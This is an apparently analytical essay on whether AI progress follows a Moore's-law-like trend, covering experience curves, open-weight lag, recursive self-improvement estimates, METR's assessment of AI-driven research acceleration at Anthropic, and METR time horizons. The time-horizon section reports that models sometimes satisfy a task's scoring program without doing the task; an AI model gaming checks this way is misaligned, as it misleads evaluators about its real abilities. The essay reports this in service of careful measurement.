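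Some faults appear only at full scale. In a 2025 talk about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said that the company could not have trained the model on exactly the same software as GPT-4. He explained that no single cluster had enough computing power, so the run had to span several, as quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Both the number and the variety of failures were a problem, according to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. One bug, in a basic function for adding numbers, occasionally produced wrong results without stopping the run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that engineers needed extensive work to isolate it.

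The same talk gives a rough idea of how much know-how had accumulated. A frontier model had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort, but Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. This is an estimate by the company's own staff rather than the result of a trial, and it leaves out the work of everyone who built the software that the small team would use.

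The pattern resembles learning within one generation of memory chips. Experience made an existing chip much easier to produce, but the next generation still needed a large new effort.

### The missing experience curve

If AI developers learn from experience as chip makers did, it should be possible to plot the cost of a fixed result against cumulative production, but it is hard to decide what counts as an AI company's production.

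Completed training runs are a poor measure of experience because large runs are few and differ greatly from one another. Experiments are closer to the source of the learning, since Hatch and Mowery found that engineers' deliberate work, rather than production volume alone, reduced defects in chip factories. But AI companies do not publish how many experiments they run, and a simple count would treat a ten-minute test the same as a month-long one. Tokens served to customers are the closest match to chips sold. They may predict the cost of running a model, but engineers learn little about how to train its successor from serving more tokens.

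The field has no accepted experience curve for model training. METR, Gundlach, and Ho and colleagues all measure progress over calendar time, as Moore did.

The speedrun can serve as a crude test of Wright's law, with records counted in place of units produced. If the law holds, training time should fall by the same percentage each time the number of records doubles.

| Records set | Training time, minutes | Fall since the previous row |
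|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.2 | |
| 10 | 7.8 | 49% |
| 20 | 2.99 | 62% |
| 40 | 2.36 | 21% |
| 81 | 1.36 | 42% |

The percentages vary too much to support a single cost decline per doubling. This is a weak test of Wright's law because the records leave out failed attempts, from which contestants also learned. But it does show that forecasters can't simply assume AI costs will follow a chip-style curve.

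### How fast know-how spreads

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download. Comparing them with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, gives a rough idea of how fast competitors catch up.

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed model rather than be statistically hard to distinguish from it. An earlier estimate for 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

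Other measures of the lag between open and closed models give different results. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

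The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more closely to tests they can see. Companies with closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the true lag may be longer than four months. However, testers often use outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup there can make an open-weight model look worse than it is, which makes the lag look longer.

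Even an exact measure of the lag would not isolate know-how, because the lag also depends on computing power. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores less than two points below GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 used roughly an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but a gap that large would suggest that Kimi's developers had learned to use compute much more efficiently. They could also have caught up partly by training on the outputs of closed models, which copies a model's abilities without revealing how its developers produced them. The lag is better evidence that a lead in capability is short-lived than that laboratories' methods leak within four months.

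### Copying code and replacing methods

Software is much easier to copy than a chip factory. Intel's Copy Exactly policy required factories to match down to the lengths of pipes, whereas a contestant in a model-training speedrun can download the current record's code and build on it. Experiments are also faster. A small training run takes minutes and a larger test may take days or weeks, while engineers in a chip factory had to wait for test wafers to pass through the remaining manufacturing steps.

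Code still doesn't contain everything that affects the result. When djdumpling ran the code for a recent record on rented H100s, it took 85.9 seconds, several seconds more than the official time, probably because the machines were set up differently. Another contestant's statistical tests showed that several records in 2025 had slightly missed the target loss. Jordan thought this was most likely because he had changed some constants while re-timing earlier code. Contestants also worked for months with a setting that the compiled program silently ignored, until an AI agent noticed the problem. Public code makes such faults easier to find, but it also lets people copy them exactly.

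Accumulated tuning can also discourage change. djdumpling tried several replacements for the optimiser and the training schedule, and most did worse. The existing parts had been tuned to one another for months, while each replacement started untuned. Adding a component was easier, because it only had to be better than nothing. A new method may therefore do worse when first tested, even if it would do better after equal tuning.

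When a new method displaces an old one despite the know-how built up around it, some of that know-how loses its value. Years of experience in tuning LSTMs became much less useful once developers moved to transformers, although their knowledge of data, GPUs and debugging carried over. Chip makers lost less of their know-how because they could keep many manufacturing steps from one generation to the next. AI developers can learn faster than chip makers did, but how long their knowledge stays useful depends on how often they change methods.

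## Whether AI can supply the research effort its progress needs

Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is that the chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. The industry met this need by hiring more people and spending more money. AI developers do the same, but their product can also do some of the research. If AI takes over enough of it, research effort could grow as fast as AI improves, even if the number of human researchers stays the same.

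Chip makers had a weaker version of this loop, since engineers designed each generation of chips on computers built from earlier ones. Many technologies help improve themselves a little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were working on the next copier. But the effect was far too small to make photocopiers improve faster and faster, so the strength of the loop matters.

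### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can drive without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. Whether this happens depends partly on the return to research. This return, which Davidson calls r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

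Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers. The table shows how long three successive doublings would take if the first took a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |

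When r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long, and the loop speeds up. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before. Even with twice as many researchers, it takes twice as long, and the loop slows down. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Moore's law.

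If people still do part of the research, doubling efficiency less than doubles total research effort, so progress needs a higher r to sustain itself. This explains why chip progress never became self-sustaining. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. At that return, each doubling of transistor counts needed to raise research effort by only about 15% (2^(1/5) = 1.15) for progress to sustain itself. Better computers evidently helped engineers by less than that. The true return was probably lower than 5, because Bloom and colleagues did not count improvements in engineers' computers as extra research effort.

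### Estimates of the return

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance or efficiency, citing a study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of several kinds of software. They also draw on further work by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill to estimate a "roughly even" chance that AI-driven software research would make progress accelerate.

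Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil's work for the seemingly opposite conclusion that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration, but they are describing progress without AI systems doing research. If the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of cumulative effort takes longer than the last, so progress slows even when r is well above 1.

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The next table applies this method to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, using logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown 2–3x a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3x.

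| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if inputs grow 2x a year | r if inputs grow 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (small training runs) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3x (initial training of language models) | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10x (all software improvements) | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The results fall on both sides of 1, so they can't settle the question. The top row matters because some innovations depend on scale, so the lower rate might be closer to what AI researchers could achieve if training compute stopped growing. An even chance is a reasonable summary of such uncertain evidence, but it is a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

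### The computing bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own reasoning. If a company had ten times as many of these researchers but no more chips, each could use only a tenth as much computing power for experiments. If every idea needs a large test run, the company can test no more ideas than before, however many its researchers come up with.

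Experiments already use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

One reply is that more or better researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and testing more ideas on small models. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each test needs. These methods work less well for innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

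How far researchers can substitute for computing power is therefore an empirical question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer it by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

More capable AI can also earn money to buy more chips, or help design better ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip design as a separate feedback loop from software. The chip design loop would be a stronger form of the one chip makers already had, but slower than the software loop because each new design has to go through a factory.

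Software could be a bottleneck as well as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could come in a spurt if AI can improve only some parts of the software. For example, suppose a training run uses half its computation on a part that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the first part's computation, the run would be only twice as efficient. Some parts also have a firm limit. A GPU kernel that already uses 50% of the chip's capacity can improve only twofold.

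### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its own research AI does. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI leads the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

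More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close human direction. None of it was fully autonomous.

Anthropic took these figures from its own internal records. The company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research had become, because AI could lead 90% of the tasks and still barely speed up research if the other 10% had always taken nearly all the time. Anthropic already has this problem in programming, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

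OpenAI's researchers also use AI much more than before. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher's daily AI spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. The chart doesn't show how much useful research that money bought.

The kind of research also matters. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. If people would soon have made the same easy improvements, the agent makes them happen sooner but leaves the harder ones undone. A burst of progress from agents could then overstate the rate they can sustain.

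### How much faster progress has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is a more direct test. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

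The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this share is very uncertain.

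Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they were at least 1.5x in September and later 1.7x. METR's figure was higher than 1.7x because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi points out that without internal models, one could still argue that capability had jumped once and that the pace had not changed lastingly.

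Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. For instance, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company's overall pace would only double. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

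METR's assessment is stronger evidence than a company's report on itself, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the removal by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

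The acceleration may also be smaller than it appears. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

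### Whether the loop sustains itself

Doubling the pace of progress does not prove that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was still adding computing power, even if that growth had not sped up. In September Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on public reports of how much AI helped engineers. They concluded that the loops were "not currently strong enough", though they seemed to be strengthening.

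The estimate is rough, and it relies partly on the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. Cunningham and Whitfill of METR wrote in a July summary of an earlier version that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

The two results are compatible, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If 15% is the threshold, then 9% gives the loop a strength of 9/15, or 0.6. An improvement that people make then leads to a second one 0.6 times as large, which leads to a third 0.36 times as large, and so on:

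1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

So in the long run, algorithmic efficiency would grow 2.5 times as fast as it would without the feedback loop. METR's twofold acceleration is not far from this, although METR measured capabilities over a single year, and later rounds of feedback take time to arrive. If the loop's strength reached 1, the speedup would have no limit, and progress could continue without growth in outside inputs.

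### Effects on the comparison with Moore's law

A loop of strength 0.6 could steepen the trend if staff and computing power kept growing as fast as before. If their growth slowed, the loop could keep the trend at its old pace. These inputs would then need only 40% of their former growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers who had needed to triple their inputs every year could multiply them by about 1.55 instead. This would resemble the chip trend, except that AI would supply much of the extra effort that chip makers had to pay people for.

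AI might also only offset falling research productivity. If improvements became harder to find as fast as AI added research effort, measured progress would continue at the same rate. A steady trend would then not be evidence that AI was contributing little.

A loop of strength 1 or more could keep the trend going after spending levelled off, but only until software approached its limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that AI models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do, and they think the limit lies well beyond human efficiency. Matching human efficiency would take about 17 doublings, compared with the 24 doublings of transistor counts in under fifty years. That would take ten and a half years at 3x a year, or five and a half at 8x a year, the average in their scenario with a strong software loop. A stronger loop speeds up progress, so it reaches the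 limit sooner unless it also raises the limit.

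## The METR time horizon as a new Moore's law

People who speak of a new Moore's law for AI often mean METR's chart of time horizons. In 2026, the Indian Express compared the chart with Moore's law and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had competed for the highest score. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said her team had not expected "such a straight line" and that she wasn't sure how long it would continue.

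### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs to do the task, not by how long the model takes. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took a few seconds. One of the harder ones, making a financial simulation run 30 times faster, took about eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one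 hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

METR then runs each model about eight times on each task, scores every run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, since the chance is one half when t equals h. β fixes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

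| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 88% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may be much more likely to complete some two-hour tasks than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

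The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. If the model's horizon is two hours, its success rate would halve with every additional two hours, so it would complete 25% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, whereas METR measured a quarter to a sixth. On METR's curve, success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies.

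### The doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the estimates with 228 tasks. The doubling time over the full period barely changed, but the recent pace was much faster.

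| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4x |
| January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| Moore's law | 2 years | 1.4x |

The Indian Express later reported a doubling time of three to four months, which means at least eightfold growth a year.

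Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. Since 2024, the time horizon grew about 17x a year on the new tasks, but about 10x a year (doubling every 109 days) on the old ones. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Moore's law doesn't have this problem because it is based on transistor counts, which don't depend on a choice of tasks.

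Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found evidence that progress sped up. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including METR's, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. But the faster pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Because that fraction can't exceed 100%, developers can increase it quickly only while it is small.

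### Where the measurement stops working

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. In January, 31 of its 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and had to estimate the rest. It now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on which tasks are included. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts it at 11 hours 59 minutes, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

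Even the easiest tasks affect the estimated horizon. The model occasionally failed tasks of under 15 minutes, and when METR counted all of those failures as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell because the fitted curve no longer had to slope gently to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply on longer ones.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of about four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to include many overestimates, which probably exaggerates the horizons of the best models. METR thinks correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

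These errors matter less for the trend than for any single model. If horizons double every four months, cutting a model's horizon from 12 hours to about seven sets it back only three months on the trend. Errors also tend to shift all models' horizons in the same direction, so METR is more confident in the slope than in any particular horizon.

Cheating causes larger discrepancies. A model may satisfy a task's scoring program without doing the task. METR looks for such runs and has people review them, but it still has to decide how to count them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which amounts to about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. The choice of scoring method alone could therefore make an extrapolation from this model that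 much too early or too late.

As of early September 2026, METR's latest addition to its chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, posted on 8 May along with the 16-hour warning. Because the chart stopped at the limit of what its tasks can measure, it can't show whether the trend has continued since.

The time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowing the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI to curve. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

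Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into hours. When they rescaled these estimates to the units of METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's. This suggests that the chart tracks something real, but that "hours of human work" is not quite the right name for it. They point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike a transistor count, which directly measures a physical quantity.

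Horizons also depend on the kind of work and on which people are timed to measure a task's length. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR's 2025 paper found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems in its code. The same fix could therefore count as a one-hour or a ten-hour task. METR generally times people without prior knowledge of the project.

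Task length predicts success well across METR's task set as a whole, and independent statisticians recovered nearly the same trend. For software tasks, then, critics go too far when they dismiss the measure as almost worthless, as Nathan Witkin does in calling it "a hair's breadth from being totally useless" (quoted in the Indian Express). The criticism is stronger against anyone who treats an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of any professional's work.

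### What happens to cost

Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, but METR's time horizon does not hold cost fixed. METR limits how much text a model can generate in a run and how long the run can last, then checks that the model had enough of both. The horizon is therefore closer to the most a model can do under generous limits. This makes it more similar to Moore's 1975 version, which tracked the most complex chips, than to his original law.

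In a hypothetical example, one model completes a two-hour task for $20, or $10 for each hour of human work. A year later, another completes a 16-hour task for $800, or $50 an hour. The time horizon has grown eightfold, but the cost per hour of human work has grown fivefold. Both models are cheaper than a person who costs $100 an hour. But if the hourly cost rose fivefold again the following year, the next model would cost $250 an hour, more than the person.

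In a separate essay, Toby Ord used METR's data on performance and spending to argue that the hourly cost of leading models at long task lengths had been rising. He considered the evidence moderate, not conclusive. If he is right, part of the growth in horizons came from spending more on each task, and a forecast of when AI will be able to do a month-long project doesn't show when companies will find it worthwhile to use AI for one.

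The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that it drops about tenfold every year. He called this far stronger than Moore's law, which he described as a doubling every 18 months. On his figures, a dollar buys 1,000 times as much after three years, compared with four times under that version of Moore's law.

Measurements broadly support a rapid fall in price, though Altman's figure is at the upper end. *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Over three years, that range compounds to a fall of between 125-fold and 1,000-fold. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looked only at open models, where competition leaves less room for changes in profit margins, and removed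 the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a fall of about threefold a year.

Altman's comparison is closer to Moore's original idea than METR's chart in one respect, because it tracks how the cost of the same thing changes. But a benchmark score is less stable than a component, because developers can tune a cheap model to a well-known test. This lowers the price of the score more than the price of the work the test is supposed to represent.

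Both trends can hold at once. In the invented example, the 16-hour task that cost $800 might cost $80 to $160 a year later, while buyers of the newest model pay even more for longer tasks. The falling price is what matters to someone who wants a fixed job done, but anyone extrapolating the frontier should check how much each point on the chart cost.

### The Wharton team's levelling curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by three University of Pennsylvania researchers, argued that METR's data fitted a levelling curve as well as an exponential one. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the time horizons of 15 leading models. Such a curve rises ever faster until its inflection point, then ever more slowly towards a ceiling. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

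A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. At the time, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The fitted curve therefore implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison favours the sigmoid. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. The Wharton team fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves. On that scale, a curve that is 10% too high for GPT-5 misses by about 14 minutes, while one that is ten times too high for GPT-2 misses by only 18 seconds, so the last few models almost entirely determine the fit. The sigmoid also has one more adjustable number than the exponential, and the researchers tested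 both curves on the data they had used to fit them. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make one of their own.

Their more elaborate model treats base models and reasoning as separate technologies and multiplies together two sigmoids, one for each. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. This model gave much the same forecast as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 could not distinguish between the two.

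The simple sigmoid failed quickly. In December 2025, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, above the implied ceiling, but that model was not among the 15. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone was weak evidence. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was still about 12 hours after METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, and even the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is twice the ceiling.

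The new result also exceeded what the existing trend predicted. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, explains that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, Opus 4.6 covered more than half of that growth within the first two months of 2026. The researcher's forecasts from a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

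This refutes the early ceiling, but not the idea that progress comes from a series of technologies that each level off. The Wharton team maintained its view in *Position*, a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, and asserted in the full title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. METR doesn't fit a sigmoid because the early part of one looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means the data can't show that a ceiling is far away.

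### Scott Alexander's argument from duration

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the Wharton forecast as its main example. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to the assumption that it will do so just when someone analyses it. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and United Nations projections have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise, but both trends continued.

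Alexander says the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what causes it. When nobody understands the cause, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, seven years ago, and so expects it to last about seven more years. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

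The figure follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted nine years at most, so at least 7/9 of its life has already passed. The chance that a random moment falls in the last 2/9 of a lifetime is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, for a trend that is a years old:

chance of ending within r years = 1 − (a / (a + r))^α

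Alexander's figure uses α = 1, which makes the median remaining life seven years, but some trends last so much longer that the average is infinite. He writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. If he means the ordinary average, α has to be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years rises to 40%. His argument doesn't establish which value is right, and he wonders what the distribution means for AI.

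The starting date matters just as much.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, start of METR's series | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, start of the faster pace | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The last row is hard to dismiss because Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape. If growth sped up in 2024, as METR's and Epoch AI's estimates suggest, the current trend is only two years old. The rule gives at least an even chance of another change by 2028, but it doesn't predict whether growth would slow down or speed up again.

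The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people started asking how long METR's trend would last once it had become dramatic. Alexander's examples are mostly trends that outlasted predictions of their end. He mentions the airspeed record, which did level off, but a fair test of the rule would need trends chosen without knowing how they turned out.

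A forecaster who knows something about causes can do much better than the rule, as Moore did in 1975. The yearly doubling of component counts was then 16 years old, so the rule with α = 1 would have given an 11% chance of a change within two years. Moore predicted a slowdown because he knew that engineers were running out of wasted space to eliminate on the chip, and the slowdown came almost immediately. One such case doesn't refute an 11% chance, but it shows why the rule is a last resort. AI forecasters also know something about causes, since they know that spending on hardware can't keep growing 2.5x a year for long.

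Alexander's argument works best as a reply to people who say the trend must end soon but offer no mechanism. It gives much less support to a forecast that the trend will last until 2033. Seven more years of doubling every seven months would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 49,000 hours, or nearly 25 years of full-time work. METR could not time people on such tasks, so it would have to replace the unit long before then, even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

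## Earlier AI forecasts that relied on Moore's law

Researchers have used computing trends to forecast AI since at least the 1980s, so some of their forecasts can now be checked. Four well-known forecasts extended an exponential trend but differed in how they related computing power to intelligence.

### Moravec and the computing power of the brain

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's processing power at 10 trillion operations a second. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

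Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions a second. This was ten times his 1988 figure, but he still expected a home computer to reach it before 2030.

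Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess-playing power equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and concluded that the chess comparison agreed with his estimate. But he had no independent measurement of that share. If he had assumed a third or a three-hundredth, he would have inferred from the same match that the brain was a tenth as powerful or ten times as powerful.

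According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, high-end desktop computers had reached 1,000 MIPS by about 1999. They needed another 100,000-fold improvement, or 16.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Year in which a desktop reaches 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|
| 12 months, Moravec's estimate for the late 1990s | 2016 |
| 18 months | 2024 |
| 20.5 months, or 1.5x a year | 2027 |
| 24 months | 2032 |

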